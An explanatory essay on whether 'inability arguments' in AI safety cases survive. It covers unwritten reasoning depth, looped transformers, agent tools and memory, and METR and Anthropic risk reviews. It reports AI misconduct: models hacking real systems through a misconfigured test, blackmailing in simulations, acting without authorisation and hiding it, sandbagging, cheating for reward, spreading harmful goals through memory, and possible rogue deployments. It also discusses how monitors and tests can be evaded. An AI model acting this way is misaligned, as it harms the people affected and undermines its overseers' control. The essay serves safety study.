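Subramani concludes that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol can manage two or three. Both models failed every time at decoding a short cipher from one example. Astra sometimes fails airport questions that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes, but it solves mathematics problems that take a good student half an hour. It probably recognises immediately how to do much of the mathematics, without working through each step a student would need.

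Extra text can help even when it carries no intermediate results. When Greenblatt appended the numbers from 1 to 300 to each question, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Counting to 500 raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. The extra tokens allow more parallel work but not a longer chain of dependent steps. But ten filler tokens lowered Astra's score on numerical questions about scheming by 14 points, and the researchers don't explain why.

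### More depth, or better use of it

Shortly before Astra's release, The Information reported that it was a looped transformer, a network that runs some of its layers more than once for each token. OpenAI has not confirmed this. In a response quoted by Raschka (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of the computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This is compatible with looping, but also with an ordinary transformer that has up to twice as many layers as GPT-4.

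If the statement is right, depth alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. Doubling the depth might take a model from two hops to four, but GPT-4 answered fewer than one in ten of Greenblatt's two-hop questions correctly. GPT-4 therefore probably failed at many tasks in one pass because it hadn't learned to do them, not because its depth ruled them out. The argument from long multiplication has the same weakness. A safety case based on what a model fails to do in one pass may stop holding after the next training run, even if the architecture stays the same.

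Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also found, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If so, developers may find it hard to make better base models without also increasing this ability. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and also linked their declining transparency to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power. Pachocki, by contrast, said the decline did not depend on changes in architecture.

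Subramani suspects that looping explains Astra's results, and finds greater intelligence an unsatisfying explanation because some mechanism must allow the additional hops. An ordinary network may store the fact it needs for the third hop in its early layers. If it finishes the second hop in a later layer, it can no longer use those early layers to retrieve the fact. A second loop through the layers would give it another chance, so even a modest increase in depth might allow several more hops. Raschka thinks it likely that Astra uses looping but expects that better training and data account for most of its performance. Nobody outside OpenAI can test either explanation without access to the network.

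### How looped and latent designs raise the limit

A looped transformer sends its internal values through the same layers more than once before it chooses a token. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs its 22 layers twice, so each token gets 44 layers of computation from 22 layers of weights. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for 192 layers of computation per token.

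Developers have reasons to loop models that are unrelated to hiding reasoning. Raschka cites a study in which looped models needed an estimated 7% to 18% less training computation than ordinary ones to reach the same loss. In another study, looping hardly changed how much information a model could store but improved its performance on multi-step mathematics, which is at least consistent with Subramani's explanation.

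Like latent steps, loops lift the TC⁰ limit only if their number grows with the size of the problem. Some designs let the number vary. Researchers trained one model of 3.5 billion weights with a random number of loops, so users can run it with 8, 32 or 64. On a test of everyday common sense, it stopped improving after about eight loops, but it kept improving on mathematics and programming.

Latent reasoning would be a much larger change, because hidden depth would then grow with every token. A "full-bandwidth" transformer reasons this way while still writing words. Its input at each step combines the newest token with the network's final internal values from the previous pass. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that hidden depth has grown slowly in open models, mostly in line with the number of layers. They expect it to keep growing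 slowly if developers only enlarge ordinary transformers, but full-bandwidth designs could increase hidden depth greatly.

It is not yet clear that such designs would make models write less. In an experiment Raschka describes, passing on the internal values shortened a one-billion-weight model's written reasoning on mathematics problems without lowering accuracy. The effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

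### Long plans and short decisions

Ward and colleagues judge that three minutes of unwritten reasoning might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to obey an instruction, whether a situation looks like a test, or which of several visible options to take. They think it is probably too little for a model to decide to behave well in training for the sake of a later goal, or to collude with other copies of itself. Twenty-five minutes would allow much more, and Astra may already have about that long if its horizon is 15 to 40 minutes.

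Counting hops gives a somewhat more reassuring picture. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) takes zero to three hops, that sandbagging careful investigators could not detect would take more, and that escaping a developer's control would take many more. The closest measurements do not settle whether these guesses are right. Astra answered 85% of the open-ended questions about strategic scheming, but answering a question about a scheme is easier than carrying one out under supervision.

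Commenters on the Astra estimate disagreed about how much planning the estimated minutes allow. One argued that even four minutes is enough for a person to consider escaping and think of harmless-looking ways to look for a route, and that a model could do this repeatedly during a long task. Another thought that 15 to 60 minutes was too little for serious long-term planning against reasonably competent developers.

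An ordinary transformer can return a finished conclusion to its first layer only by writing a token. Without doing so, it can work out the same conclusion repeatedly but can't build a long unwritten argument on it. Its actions can partly make up for this, because they change the situation it sees next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on unfamiliar games that take many moves. In one of two test set-ups, Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none" and 98.6% at the maximum. Even a long plan may therefore need little unwritten reasoning at any point if the next step is always fairly obvious from the current situation.

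Plans that require working out many new steps still seem to leave traces. OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that it normally needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to solve them secretly while working on a programming task. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions, and knew to look for unrelated mathematics, caught it every time. This is good evidence that Astra could not hide long calculations in ordinary-looking text. It does not protect against decisions that Astra can make in a single pass, and AISI's results suggest that such decisions can now draw on far more reasoning than in the previous model.

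## Does the argument hold for a whole agent system?

Developers now usually run language models inside agent systems. The theorems behind the per-pass hardness argument apply to a single network, so they don't establish limits on the system around it. The system can do everything the model can do alone, because it doesn't have to use its tools, and it may be able to do much more.

With the agent system in place of the model, the argument becomes:

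1. To do X, the system has to compute some function $f$ or get its value from somewhere.
2. Training cannot put $f$ in the weights of any model in the system.
3. No combination of written steps, tools, external memory and other models gives the system $f$.
4. Therefore the system cannot do X.

### The premises, applied to a system

The claim that X requires $f$ was already poorly supported for a single model, and it is harder to defend for a system of agents and tools. An agent that needs a password doesn't have to break encryption if someone has left the password in a file. Several agents can also divide a task so that each does something ordinary and none of them computes $f$.

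The claim about training may be true of every model in the system and still matter little. It also assumes that the weights don't change after the developer has trained them. An agent with enough computing power could write a program that generates worked examples of $f$, then train another model on them.

The claim that nothing else supplies $f$ now has to cover every program the agent might write and every file or website it might read. A developer can make the claim more plausible by removing tools. Without an interpreter, a network connection or lasting storage, the system is little more than a model that writes out steps. But the argument then depends on how the developer set up the system, and a mistake in the setup could invalidate it.

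Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such mistakes. An outside partner had built tests of the models' hacking skills in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet, and Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An argument that Claude could not reach outside computers would have held only for the system the testers meant to run.

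### Which limits survive

The table shows what each of three aids does to four limits on what a model can do.

| Limit | Written steps | Running code | External memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of one forward pass | Removed: each token carries a result back to the first layer | Removed: the program runs between passes | Removed: a later pass can read a stored result and continue |
| What gradient descent can learn | Removed if training showed the steps or rewards can find them | Removed if the model can write a program that computes or learns the function | Removed if the memory holds the function or a method for computing it |
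| Storage in the weights | Remains for facts that follow no rule | Remains for such facts, unless the program can read them from a file | Removed |
| Hardness of the problem itself | Remains | Remains | Remains, unless someone has stored the answer |

With all three aids, the only remaining limit is the hardness of the problem itself. For example, a 128-bit encryption key has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, and neither longer chains of thought nor a larger memory would help much. Parity with noise is another example if it is as hard as most researchers believe.

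This limit rests on conjectures. Trying every key would take far too long, but nobody has proved that no faster method exists. Proving that even one standard encryption method has no efficient attack would also prove that P and NP differ, a famous open problem.

Such assumptions sometimes fail. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, a candidate for a US encryption standard meant to resist quantum computers, in about an hour on a single processor core. Their attack does not affect the methods that became standards. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. Some results in learning theory depend on the same kind of assumption, including Joshi and colleagues' result about learning a threshold rule from answers alone.

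A safety argument that relies on a problem being hard should use one that people have studied for a long time, and even then a new model may find a shortcut. The argument also works only if the dangerous task requires solving that problem. Most of what an agent would do to deceive its developers, such as writing a misleading message or choosing which test results to report, does not seem to require solving a hard problem.

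### Learning outside the weights

An agent that keeps notes can change its behaviour long after training has ended. Let $w$ be the model's weights, $M_t$ the contents of its memory at time $t$, and $x_t$ the task in front of it. The system's action $a_t$ and its next memory are then

$$a_t = \pi_w(x_t, M_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, r_t),$$

where $\pi_w$ is the model's way of choosing actions, $r_t$ is what the agent observes after acting, and $U$ is whatever procedure updates the memory. Learning-hardness results limit how $w$ can come to depend on a hidden target when gradient descent sets it. They place no such limit on $M_t$, because $U$ can be any program the agent is able to run.

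In the parity example, an agent that has used Gaussian elimination to find the 8 relevant bits out of 64 can write their positions in a note, which takes about 32 bits of information. It can then answer every question about that parity by reading the note and adding up those eight bits. The agent's weights have not changed, but tests before and after it writes the note will show that it has learned the function.

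Stored programs have a similar effect. In *Voyager* (2023), Guanzhi Wang and colleagues connected GPT-4 to Minecraft without changing the model's weights. The agent wrote short programs for tasks such as making a tool, ran them in the game and revised them when they failed. It saved the programs that another call to GPT-4 judged successful. For a new task, it looked up the saved programs with the most relevant descriptions and could use them in new ones.

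The researchers then moved Voyager to a new world, took away its possessions and let it keep its library. It completed unfamiliar tasks in fewer attempts than a version without the library. When the researchers gave the library to a different agent, AutoGPT, it completed some tasks it had previously failed. Voyager had therefore stored what it learned in the library's files, and another system could use it without any training.

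Minecraft skills are harmless, and GPT-4 already had to be able to write each program. But the experiment shows why testing a newly trained model covers only the agent's initial behavior. After six months of work, an agent may behave quite differently than it did with an empty memory, even though its weights haven't changed. To extend a safety argument to the later agent, a developer would have to limit what the memory can hold or check its contents as they change.

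### Arguing from what the model tends to do

The best way to repair the argument starts by distinguishing computation from aims. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives and a database returns whatever record someone requests, but the model determines what to do with the results. A defender of the argument can therefore replace the claim that the system is unable to compute $f$ with the claim that training did not give the model a *disposition* to use its tools for X, meaning a tendency to use them that way in certain circumstances.

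This version has the practical advantage that a developer would not have to repeat the argument for every new tool. The disposition is in the weights, so it is present in any system that uses the model, and a faster interpreter or a larger database does not by itself make the model more inclined to misuse its tools.

But the repaired argument loses the mathematical support that made the original attractive. No theorem shows that training cannot produce a tendency to call a tool for a harmful purpose, and choosing to make such a call may take very little computation. A defender of the argument therefore has to study what training has produced, and current methods for this are limited.

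OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that no one can test a model in every possible environment, so developers rely on proxies. Its tests check, for example, whether agents get around explicit restrictions, hide obstacles from users or take destructive actions. But a model may recognise a test and act differently. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what was expected of them in a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, contrary to what one might expect. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Such tests may therefore be more reliable for comparing two models than for estimating how often either will misbehave.

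Old tests can also stop being informative. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes an earlier test in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive at a simulated company in 96 of 100 runs. Several later Claude models never did so in that test, but Anthropic warned that they might already know about it. In newer simulations that used other methods, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without authorisation in 19 of 20 runs of one scenario and hid what it had done in 11 of them. The researchers chose scenarios likely to expose failures, so these rates do not describe ordinary use, but they do show that a zero rate on one test is weak evidence about results on the next.

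Some researchers doubt that the evidence can yet support strong claims about dispositions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may only have taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback, thinks current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). He warns that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating. If he is right, the disposition argument fails for a reason unrelated to tools.

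### Aims that arrive as text

Another objection is that even if a model's training went well, prompts and notes can give it new aims, though tools may not. Developers train models to adopt the aims they read in a prompt, since a model that didn't would be useless as an assistant. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models were taking part in hacking tests. The task of breaking into computers and the false belief that the computers were simulated both came from outside the weights.

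A harmless aim can also lead to harm when the instructions leave a gap. Exame describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out examples of how to use web pages. It found a page about an unsolved murder, filled in the page's form with a made-up tip and sent it to the police. The instructions ruled out several sensitive actions but did not mention submitting forms. According to Anthropic, the message went to spam and never reached the investigation.

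If an agent system has lasting memory, a goal can persist after the session where it began. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that write a harmful goal into memory when they cannot reach it in their current session. A later agent that does not have the goal may then read it.

A defender can reply that text has no effect unless the model is disposed to act on it. The same note might lead one model to pursue the goal and another to report it. This is correct and saves the repaired argument, but the developer now has to support a much broader claim, that the model behaves acceptably after reading any text it is likely to meet, including false information, notes from earlier sessions and messages from other agents. OpenAI tests part of this by checking whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents, and is still extending its tests to more of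 the software in which its models run.

Nobody can test all such texts, and tests on a sample are evidence only about similar texts. An agent's memory may come to include material that no tester anticipated.

A dispute about the hacking incidents shows how hard it can be to separate the model from its circumstances. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of criticisms in which Nathan Calvin cites a letter from Anthropic to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from this statement. Both explanations can be true, since the misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, and their dispositions help to explain why they went ahead once they could.

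### Where the system ends

Anyone making a claim about an agent system has to decide what the system includes. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, faced this problem when they revised Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure of opaque serial depth. They wanted a rule for deciding which points count as readable that a developer could apply before training a model.

They call a point in the computation *natural-language-rooted* if it meets three conditions:

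- Training on human-understandable material first taught the model what to output there. Such material can include code and images as well as prose.
- The model can output only tokens whose meanings come from that training, apart from a few markers with fixed meanings, such as one for the end of a text.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its internal values.

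The *natural-language-rooted depth* of a system is the length of the longest path through its computation that avoids all such points. The system's depth is again that of the shallowest suitable circuit, but each gate can now apply any function to two 32-bit numbers, and the circuit can have at most $10^{26}$ gates. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, $d$ internal values per position and a text of $S$ tokens, the depth is roughly

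$$L\,(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17).$$

With 60 layers, 4,096 values per position and 131,072 tokens, this gives $60 \times (48 + 17 + 17) = 4{,}920$.

Sheffield and colleagues apply the measure to whole AI systems, including agents with memory and groups of agents that work together. The table shows how they treat the parts of a system.

| Part of the agent's work | Effect on the measured depth |
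|---|---|
| Text notes that later sessions read | None |
| A text summary that replaces earlier text | None |
| Text messages between agents | None |
| Stored internal values that later sessions read | Grows with the longest chain of such memories |
| Internal values that agents send one another | Grows with the longest chain of such messages |
| Updates to the weights during a task | Grows with each update, by default |
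| Updates to the weights between tasks | None: training is outside the system |
| A computer or person that the agent reaches through a tool | None: both are outside the system |

An agent built on the 60-layer transformer has a depth of 4,920 after one session, and the same depth after a thousand sessions of reading and writing text notes. If it stored internal values instead, and one forward pass in each session read the latest item and replaced it, the chain would have a depth of about 4.9 million after a thousand sessions.

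This boundary makes sense for measuring how much a model can work out without writing anything readable. A program that runs for a billion steps adds nothing to the hidden depth, because the model has to request it and read its result in text. The measure therefore doesn't show what the whole system is unable to do, since an agent with very little hidden depth can still use a computer to solve problems that no forward pass could.

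The boundary also leaves some cases unclear. A group of agents that exchange internal values counts as one system, while a computer that an agent calls is outside the system. It isn't obvious which rule should apply if the agent uses that computer to run a second neural network with latent reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues recognise a related danger in training. A model with little hidden depth could learn from the outputs of a model with much more, and might pick up skills it could not have developed alone, such as hiding messages in its text. They suggest that companies disclose when they train models in this way.

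A low depth does not guarantee that people can follow the text either. If reinforcement learning gradually turns a model's reasoning into shorthand that nobody understands, the measured depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a number that developers can calculate in advance, and they recommend measuring separately how well monitors can follow the text.

Someone also has to read what the agents write. Anthropic had records of all four hacking incidents, but it did not find one from January 2026 until August. Its original search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a group of tests with internet access. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, using an automatic filter to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The agents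 had left their plans and actions in text, but that did not lead anyone to stop them at the time.

### Inability arguments in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Many include an *inability argument*, a claim that the system could not cause a particular harm even if it tried. Developers and outside evaluators mostly base these arguments on tests of agents with tools rather than on theorems about networks.

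Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) gave an early example in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They judged that Anthropic's models of summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They combined two arguments, each made with moderate confidence: that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals, and that it could not carry out complex sabotage without detection.

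In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, accepts that Opus 4 could do short, "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without anyone noticing. It considers serious sabotage unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. METR's position resembles the weaker form of the per-pass hardness argument, which allows for short hidden decisions but not for long hidden plans. However, METR relied on evidence about what the model could do and did not claim that training could never teach it more.

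Later reviews put more weight on agents. In its March 2026 review of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used its own estimates of the longest software tasks the model could complete as an agent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), the report's main finding was that these agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, in which agents run without their developer's permission, but could not make it highly robust. METR's assessment left out subtler ways AI might weaken human control.

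The result depends heavily on whether the test covers a model without chain of thought or a whole agent. According to the same summary, the agents could handle tasks that take people more than two days. In the *Think Fast* study, the best model from early 2026 had a no-CoT time horizon of about three minutes. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but anyone who had used the three-minute figure to argue that the agents were incapable would have badly underestimated them. In its June progress report, METR (2026) also describes agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, in cases where progress was easy to verify.

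Including tools in a test doesn't guarantee that the test covers the system in use. Exame reported in October that Anthropic, after its incidents, had restricted internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that in November the company was still holding back many evaluations that need internet access. The restriction makes the tests safer to run, but a model without internet access may fail at a task a deployed agent could do.

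Poor tools can have the same effect. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results from a biological-risk test of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which teams had serious operational problems. Anthropic traced the problems to particular product features and tool use, not necessarily to the model's ability. If a test fails for that reason, better software around the same model could reverse the result.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines several kinds of argument. Its case about misalignment begins with the claim that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", which is an argument from inability. The next three claims are about dispositions: that known misalignment is expected to do little harm, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that misalignment limited to certain situations is also expected to do little harm. Further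 claims rely on safeguards such as monitoring and sandboxes.

The report also lists ways this case could fail. The models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, or their capabilities and dispositions might change suddenly as models grow. The jump in unwritten reasoning between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra suggests that such a sudden change is realistic, at least for capabilities.

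Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is weaker evidence than a full investigation.

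If they are right, the disposition argument was not yet strong enough to replace the argument from inability. The conclusion would then need fresh support whenever a new model or better tools made the system more capable.

METR's reviews of a related risk show how soon this can happen. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research and development. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's newer models, those of July 15, was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

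Inability arguments also seem to be staying valid for less time. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a safety margin equal to one year of progress at the old pace would last a little over six months.
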